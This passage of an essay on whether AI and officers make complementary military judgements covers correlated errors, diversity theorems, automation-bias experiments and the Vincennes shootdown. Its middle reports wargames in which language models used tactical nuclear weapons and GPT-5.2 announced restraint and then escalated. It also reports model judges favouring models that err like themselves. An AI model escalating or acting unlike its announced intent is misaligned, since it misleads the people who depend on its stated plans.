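Q² for two machines = 2m²/(1 + r(MM))

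Q² for a human and a machine = (h² + m² − 2r(HM)hm)/(1 − r(HM)²)

Here r(HH), r(MM) and r(HM) are the correlations within each kind of pair. Steyvers and colleagues say there is complementarity when the mixed pair has a higher Q than both the human pair and the machine pair. Synergy instead compares the mixed pair with the better of its own members. Complementarity is the more useful test for a commander who could spend the same hour consulting a machine or another experienced officer.

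In the experiment, the correlation was about 0.7 between two humans and about 0.4 between a human and a machine. With h set at 1, two equally able humans have a Q² of 2/1.7, or 1.18. Pairing a human with a machine gives a slightly higher Q² of 1.19 if the machine's signal is 0.8, but only 1.11 if it is 0.7. The mixed pair matches the two humans when the machine's signal is about 0.79. At these correlations, a machine up to about a fifth weaker than the officer is a better second judge than another officer of the same ability as the first.

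Lower correlation usually helps the mixed pair, but only while the ratio of the weaker signal to the stronger is greater than r(HM). When the ratio equals r(HM), the weaker judge adds nothing to the stronger one. When it is below r(HM), higher correlation improves the result, because the weaker judge's scores then consist mostly of noise that the stronger judge shares. A program can use those scores to estimate the noise and subtract it, which a commander is unlikely to do by intuition.

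To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of severity. They asked 145 people to sort the images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same images. A human paired with a machine often beat both two humans and two machines, even when one partner was less accurate, but only if the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range. AlexNet, an older classifier, was so weak that pairing it with a human did not always beat pairing two humans. The model predicts that this range would have been wider if human and machine errors had been uncorrelated, but would still have been limited.

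Confidence ratings made the pairs much more accurate. On the most distorted images, combining only the chosen labels gave 63.6 per cent accuracy. Adding the people's confidence raised it to 68.6 per cent. Adding the machine's confidence as well, and correcting for the mistakes each judge tended to make in each category, raised it to 74.8 per cent. Asking officers how sure they are takes almost no effort, so a headquarters could easily do the same.

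The rest of the setup is harder to copy. The participants never saw a machine's answer, and no person decided whom to follow. A statistical program combined the judgments after learning each judge's habits from images whose correct labels were known. An army can get such labels more easily for vehicles than for river crossings. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, write that synergy is well documented when a program combines independent judgments this way, but that the record is much less encouraging when a person has to weigh the AI's advice.

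### Can diversity beat ability?

In planning, one person can improve another's draft, as well as average their answers or choose between them. The best-known result about such teamwork is Page and Lu Hong's theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

In an example adapted from Romaniega, four plans, A to D, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Each planner takes a draft and either improves it or leaves it alone.

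| Draft | Value | Planner 1 turns it into | Planner 2 turns it into | Planner 3 turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

Averaged over the four possible drafts, Planner 1 scores 12/16 and each of the others 11/16. Planner 1 gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred identical copies of Planner 1. Planners 2 and 3, taking turns, can move from A to B to C, and together they average 13/16. So on average value, two weaker but different planners beat any number of copies of the best one, although Romaniega writes that no group without Planner 1 can outperform Planner 1 here. All three planners together always reach D.

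Hong and Page's general result rests on these assumptions:

- All the problem solvers value the possible solutions in the same way, and no two solutions have the same value.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and repeating one's own method achieves nothing further.
- No single solver always finds the best solution, but whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one solver can improve it.
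- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- The solvers work in relay until nobody can improve the result, and there is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N1 < N such that N1 solvers drawn at random do better than the best N1 of another N solvers drawn at random.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in the 2014 article *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this does little more than restate the assumptions. Thompson's illustration has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group containing all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best solution. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and the best fifty solvers are kept, they will all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The first group's win is therefore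 unsurprising. It is also no guide to hiring staff, because people do not come in identical copies. Ten people told to paint a house would divide up the walls, while ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same one.

Thompson also found an error in the original paper, which did not require every solution to have a different value. Without that requirement the theorem is false, because solvers can move between equally good solutions without ever reaching the best. Adding the requirement repairs the proof. Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and showed little appreciation of how social scientists use mathematics. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, take an intermediate position that seems right. They accept the proof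 and agree that it depends on diversity, but point out that it shows only that suitable group sizes exist. It does not show whether a particular team would do better with a more able member or a more unusual one.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is more persuasive. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gave each a random value. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 4, 5 and 12, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine. Groups of randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.82 and groups of top performers 92.53, and the random groups scored higher in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs.

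Thompson had also reproduced the effect but attributed it to randomness. Groups that Thompson chose for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random group. The fault lay in the measure of diversity, which Thompson took from Hong and Page. It compares two lists of steps position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups with as many different step lengths as possible, those groups beat the random ones. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also argues that diversity explains the effect.

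A better objection to the simulation is that its values are random, so a method that works on one problem is no more likely than any other to work on the next, and the top performers are only lucky. Grim and colleagues made the problems smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values and skill carried over from one problem to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothness, the top performers did slightly better than the random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). The random groups did better again when solvers had a much wider range of steps to choose from, while reducing the group size helped the top performers. Reijula and Kuorikoski noticed that in nearly half of the original simulation's runs, the random group's members between them had every available step length. The group could therefore try them all, but a staff with three days to cross a river cannot try every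 option.

Military planning is likely to resemble the smoother problems, because moving a bridge 100 metres along the bank usually changes little, and an officer who has planned ten crossings will probably plan the eleventh better. A commander with one machine is also a very small group. For both smoother problems and small groups, the simulations give more weight to ability than the theorem's reputation suggests. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, reports that earlier research had found diversity mattered more than ability when people estimated quantities, but less in difficult technical problems.

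The assumption that nobody ever makes a solution worse may be the least realistic one for a headquarters. Romaniega shows how much depends on it by proving a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. In his theorem, one member of the diverse group makes a single solution worse, and the group stops whenever two members keep undoing each other's changes. The diverse group then sometimes fails, while the able group always succeeds. Romaniega chose these assumptions to suit his conclusion, much as he accuses Hong and Page of doing, but it is easy to imagine a planner who sometimes makes things worse, such as a language model that adds a nonexistent road to a plan. In Hong and Page's model, everyone would notice and reject that change because all the solvers can tell which of two plans is better. Their theorem therefore assumes the third premise of the military argument, that the commander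 and the machine have this ability.

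## How far machines and officers err on different cases

The second premise of the military argument is that people and machines make mistakes on different cases. Even a commander who could always tell a better plan from a worse one would gain nothing from a machine that made the same mistakes as the commander. To test the premise, researchers would have to give people and machines the same decisions, mark every answer right or wrong, and count the cases both get wrong. Much of the evidence on command comes instead from crisis games, in which people and language models face the same decisions but there is rarely a right answer.

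Without right answers to check against, it is hard to tell a mistake from a difference in disposition, such as a greater willingness to take risks. Differences in disposition, like differences in values, are not errors for the commander to correct.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of people and language models. In the study, 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in an invented crisis between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team recommended when the carrier group should open fire and how it should use a new AI weapon. In the second, the team planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves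 offered 21 actions in all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, with instructions to simulate a discussion among six human players.

The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions. The difference was not statistically significant on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for targeting more often. Human teams that began with de-escalation turned to aggressive actions in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4 did so 73 per cent of the time, which was within the margin of error of the human figure.

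Unlike human players, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the actions chosen. A headquarters that asked one of these models to play a cautious lawyer and then a bold cavalry officer might have received much the same advice from both.

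None of these figures measures error, because the game deliberately has no best action. It also consists of a single crisis in eight variants, so it could not show whether experts and models err on different cases.

A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), covers more situations but has weaker human players. It used four simulations that American universities had run with groups of graduate students, on the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China tension over trade and Taiwan, and an American wildfire. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a menu of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, chose from the same menus.

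In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students from 25 per cent (Grok) to 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, roughly what picking at random from such menus would give. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. A simpler possible explanation is that the students chose again after hearing and discussing the results of the first round, whereas each model, under the published prompt, had to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer.

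Solopova and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 once they added the students, so the models agreed with one another only slightly more than the combined group did. The models' reasons were more alike than their choices. All six justified their choices mainly by stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about how to beat an opponent. Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement with people does not measure quality.

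### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

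Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, the median of its highest level in each game was 900 with a deadline and 175 in open-ended games. It lost all its open-ended games against other models and won 75 per cent of those with a deadline.

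These results describe only the models' readiness to escalate, which itself depends on the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. When the players had no set goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered. Still, it would be unwise to call a model a hawk or a dove based on one game.

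Payne's games also had no human players. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that one can learn little from such contests about a nuclear conflict that people control. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that for now open-ended wargames should be used to expose failures in models, and that passing one does not show that a model is safe to use in a real crisis.

The forecasts are more useful for the second premise, because each can be checked against the opponent's next action. The average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. In some of the games with deadlines, Claude and Gemini noted signs that GPT-5.2 might be about to strike, but predicted restraint because it had held back before. Payne compares GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate its opponents to the miscalculations that preceded the First World War. If models share this failing with statesmen, a model's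 second opinion may not help much in a crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, likewise warn that AI may amplify human blind spots. But no officer made forecasts in the same games, so we can't use them to measure how much the errors of models and officers overlap.

### Tests with right answers

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, came closer to a direct test. They gave the same ten battle scenarios, stripped of names, dates and places, to three models (ChatGPT-o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) and to officers ranging from new graduates to senior commanders. Participants predicted the winner, identified turning points and traced causes and effects. They were scored on precision (the share of a participant's points that were right) and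 recall (the share of the right points that the participant made). The researchers conclude that models can usefully support officers but that AI-led command would be premature.

The answer key is questionable because Doumanas and colleagues took their scenarios from a company that makes miniature wargames, and some of these "historical battles" never happened. One is a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977, which has no real outcome to check answers against. The researchers also ran each model five times and analysed the fifth answer because it was the most complete, which favours the models.

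Precision and recall measure how well each participant did, but not whether two participants made the same mistakes. Doumanas and colleagues have published all the answers and the facts they used to mark them, so anyone could now work out how far the officers' errors overlap with the models'. This would be cheaper than running another wargame.

Other evidence on officers is less direct. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that, in experiments with staff officers of US Army Northern Command, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. An officer with a map and a notebook could often catch these failings. But when the US Army War College gave ChatGPT a mock oral examination in strategy on 3 February 2026, it earned an A-minus in all three categories. A model that answers so much like a good graduate probably reflects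 much of what the college teaches, possibly including its mistakes.

The best measured support for the second premise comes from work on images. Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, against 0.7 between two people, which shows that a person's errors overlapped less with a machine's than with another person's. This advantage may shrink, since Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's (cited in Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*).

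People and machines can also do badly at different times. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had 80 online workers defend a small computer network against an attacking program for 40 rounds, and had automated defenders play the same game. People tended to repeat a choice that had just worked and drop one that had failed, a pattern the automated defenders did not show. People did better than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, worse in the next ten and better again after that. An average over the whole game would have hidden these differences, though they were small and the players were not officers.

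### Errors that language models share

A staff that consults several language models hopes that one will catch another's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
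|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, 14,042 questions | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace, 12,032 questions | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

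Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because examination writers include tempting ones that people would probably often agree on too. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share an error. But neither problem easily explains why models from the same company have more errors in common than models from different companies.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that allows for accuracy. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent. They therefore match in 82 per cent of cases by chance alone. The simplest version of the measure is

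similarity = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

If the two models match in 91 per cent of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that they are no more similar than expected by chance, and 1 means that they are always right and wrong together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability that each model gave to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

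Suppose two models get the same ten questions wrong, and each question has four possible answers. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, they would disagree on six or seven of the ten, and the staff would know to check those again. At the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm, they would disagree on only four, and on the other six their agreement would appear to confirm a wrong answer.

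Having one model check another's plan doesn't solve the problem, because the checker will tend to miss errors it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own. One large Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 per cent and a Llama model at 67 per cent, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two.

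Both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions, while military decisions such as how to cross a river have no fixed list of answers. The studies still give good reason to count a group of language models as fewer independent advisers than there are models.

### How use could reduce the difference

Officers and machines may become more alike by working together. When a language model writes the first draft of a plan and planners adjust it, their ideas converge because they all start from similar drafts. Officers who seldom plan from scratch also become worse at it. Many headquarters use the same model, so they all miss the same alternatives.

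Psychologists call the first step anchoring. People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little, an effect that is well established for numerical estimates. For written work, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested the first two steps together in 2024 by offering some writers AI-generated ideas for short stories. Readers rated these writers' stories better on average, but the stories were more alike than those of writers who worked alone. Similarly, AI suggestions could improve each headquarters' plan while making plans across an army more alike.

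The models' own ideas also vary less than people's. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that one model's code varied less than its training code. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not remove the problem, so asking the same model for a fourth course of action may produce a variation on the first.

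Some evidence of skill decay comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Applying the result to officers is conjecture, because planning a river crossing is very different from spotting a growth, and officers may never have had much practice at such planning outside exercises. An army could test for skill decay by having officers plan without the software before they receive it and again a year later.

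The spread of Maven and GenAI.mil already shows the last step, though shared software does not always mean shared judgement. Two headquarters may use Maven for the same map and still have people draw up both plans. Some parts of the sequence therefore have much stronger support than others, and it remains conjecture that together they would make a whole army's plans alike.

### Monoculture and the commander's eye

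Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models and so share their errors. Kim and colleagues simulated its effects on hiring. Twenty firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and any good set of firms would have rejected them. But a good applicant whom one model underrated had little chance with the others. In military planning, a good crossing site that one model underrated might likewise have little chance with other models.

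Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply the idea to commanders. They start from what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see where and when to act. They argue that commanders develop this intuition by repeatedly making their own judgements, and keep it only through experience. If officers habitually defer to a machine (automation bias), they get less of that practice. If their machines also share a design, the force loses the variety of minds that might notice something new, a deception or a surprise attack. Political and ethical choices built into the software also become hard for commanders to see.

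On this view, a machine could give better advice than officers in every exercise and still leave an army worse off in ten years, because fewer officers would be able to recognise a case the machine gets wrong. Comparing their accuracy today would not measure this loss.

The argument is plausible, but independent practice may be less effective training than the argument implies. Intuition improves when people find out whether they were right, and a peacetime commander may plan only a few large operations a year, against an imaginary enemy. Software that lets an officer fight the same crossing fifty times against a varied opponent could provide more practice than the old method. It matters whether the officer decides before seeing the machine's answer. Good intuition also doesn't guarantee diversity, since two commanders from the same college may have learned to see the same things.

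### Doctrine, coordination and the enemy

Armies have always standardised thought for good reasons, which is a reasonable reply to worries about monoculture. Doctrine gives officers common terms and methods, so a brigade can join an unfamiliar division and understand its orders. In the 1995 US Army test mentioned earlier, planners who followed a structured process did better than others. A shared picture also helps neighbouring units avoid shelling each other. Even in hiring, Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average.

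Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on how many failures a force can survive at once. Suppose five divisions each have a 10 per cent chance of falling for an enemy feint. If they judge independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is fooled, but only one chance in 100,000 that all five are. If they all follow the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all five are fooled and a 90 per cent chance that none is. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases. An army that would lose its whole front if one division failed should therefore prefer the shared model, while an army that can rescue one division but not five should prefer independent judgements.

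Doctrine is also only partly comparable to a shared model. Officers learn from it how to plan, but they decide for themselves what to do at a particular river. They can read doctrine, argue about it in journals and deliberately depart from it. Officers who use the same model may all get the same suggested crossing, and the reasons for it may be hard to inspect. It therefore seems sensible to standardise maps, terms and the format of orders, while keeping separate judgements about the enemy's intentions.

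Sameness also makes a force easier to predict. An enemy can read another army's field manuals but can't learn from them where a particular division will cross. If that army's staff used a commercial language model, the enemy could enter the terrain and forces into the same model a thousand times and prepare for the most common answer. A similar model might work nearly as well, because the better ones are so alike. The prediction would be imperfect because the enemy would lack the staff's secret information and exact instructions, and League and Dawson's games show how much instructions can matter. The small Fort Leavenworth trial of planning software found no sign that the software made plans more predictable, but it did not test a language model.

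Payne's games show how predictability can harm a player and how the player can exploit it. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited this record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won. An enemy who relies on a model to predict a commander is in danger when the commander departs from the prediction.

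Being different can therefore be worth some loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite work by Raghavan on a competition that rewards players for being both right and unlike their rivals. A player in it may do better with a different model than with the most accurate one. Similarly, the southern river crossing may be the best plan on paper but become the worst once the enemy expects it. The commander can then choose the northern ford if the staff have planned for it.

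## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose the staff prefer the northern ford and the machine recommends the southern crossing. Even if they tend to make different mistakes, the commander gains nothing from the machine without being able to tell which is right this time. The third premise of the military argument is that commanders can do this. Nobody can check afterwards which crossing would have been better, so researchers have tested the premise on easier questions, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.

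### Four possible outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can follow or reject it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a strike on a truck that a classifier has mislabelled as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a launcher that the classifier missed.

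Bias means relying on the machine more than its accuracy warrants, and a single case rarely proves it. If a classifier is right 95 times in 100 and an officer knows nothing else about the vehicles, the officer should follow it every time, even though this means following wrong advice five times in 100. Detecting bias therefore requires many cases. It also requires counting both kinds of error, because an officer can avoid ever following wrong advice by rejecting everything, or avoid ever rejecting right advice by accepting everything.

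Governments have paid more attention to automation bias than to algorithm aversion. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias, and a 2025 draft from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that governments focus on it because AI errors now tend to look plausible and because people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. They add that algorithm aversion can do just as much damage.

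### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. They had 10 seconds to answer in the easier test rounds and 7 in the harder ones.

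In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers actually decided at random whether the advice was right, so under either description it was no more reliable than a coin toss.

Kahn and colleagues counted the two errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

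| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice (automation bias) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right (algorithm aversion) | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching to wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages for each group differ because they cover different sets of rounds. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3 per cent comes from a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, 870 across the two groups. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, leaving out the rounds with right advice roughly doubles the rate. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Its figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how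 often officers will follow a machine when it is wrong.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting right advice if they did not switch, and acknowledge that some may simply have been confident in their first answer. The count also seems to include many rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, because it covers 516 rounds and the design would have given cadets AI advice in only about 524 of the 1,180 easier rounds they played. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

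This would explain why the rates are so high. If the advice was right in half of the rounds, participants "rejected" right advice about nine times in ten. It also makes the similarity between the groups misleading. Cadets averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If cadets also gave more right first answers in the test, they had fewer reasons to switch, and this way of counting should have made them look more averse to advice than the civilians. It did not, so they may have accepted corrections more readily. The published totals cannot settle this, but they are weak evidence that officers reject good advice nearly half the time.

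The finding on automation bias is more secure, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The cadets were also volunteers from one selective American college, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for whether participants were cadets or civilians, which gives little support to AI training as the explanation.

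Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing, while civilians made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group. Paying attention to testing is a good habit for an officer, but it could not help in this experiment because the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others.

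### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). In it, 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the nine countries, did the same task. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it more accurately.

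The pattern of switching fits this prediction. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who got all five practice questions right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

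However, the switching figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so switching is not the same as bias. A better test of the third premise is whether people switched at the right times. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches prompted by an algorithm were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with an extensive background. This suggests that people can learn whom to follow. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways.

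If the pattern reflects learning, a short introductory course could make soldiers more willing to follow a machine before it makes them better at judging one. An army could test this by measuring reliance before the course, just after it, and after months of use.

### What future officers think of AI

Surveys of trust are easier to run than experiments, but they may not predict whether an officer will follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets and civilians whether they agreed with several statements about AI. The table shows the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

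| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI but also more aware of its dangers, and less likely to think it was more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues report similarly mixed views in Lushenko and Sparrow's 2024 research, where cadets trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it.

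One overall trust score would have hidden these differences, since the two groups' averages were almost the same (0.61 for cadets, 0.59 for civilians, on a 0–1 scale). Attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice either. An army that wants to know how its officers will use a machine should watch them use it, and preferably include some officers who have commanded units, because cadets have not.

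### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the data on the crew's consoles.

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the disaster. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Stanley Center cites it as an example of automation bias, saying that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

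The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), is closer to the first account but does not fully support either. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It supplied data such as altitude and speed, and people had to work out what the aircraft was.

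The ship's recordings show that the data were right. The airliner climbed steadily and transmitted only a civilian identification code. But on a separate indicator, a crewman saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The indicator did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds it kept receiving signals from near the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

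Another crewman then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking his own console. The captain was occupied with the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not show altitude in real time. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort information to fit the attack they expected.

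At least one officer correctly suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. He jumped up and told the captain, who raised a hand to acknowledge it. The team therefore had accurate data as well as this suggestion, but it followed the people who were wrong.

Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Crowe doubted the errors were decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored radio warnings would have seemed threatening anyway. General Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

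Vincennes is therefore an imperfect example of algorithm aversion. The crew failed to use correct data, but showed little sign of distrusting the machine. The air-defence adviser trusted colleagues he had found reliable, and did not look at the display that contradicted them. The false F-14 report also began with a real signal on a poorly designed indicator. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) includes Vincennes among four case studies of how flaws in developing and buying software contribute to military accidents.

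The crew's mistake reached the public when Crowe initially announced that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Patriot, 2003

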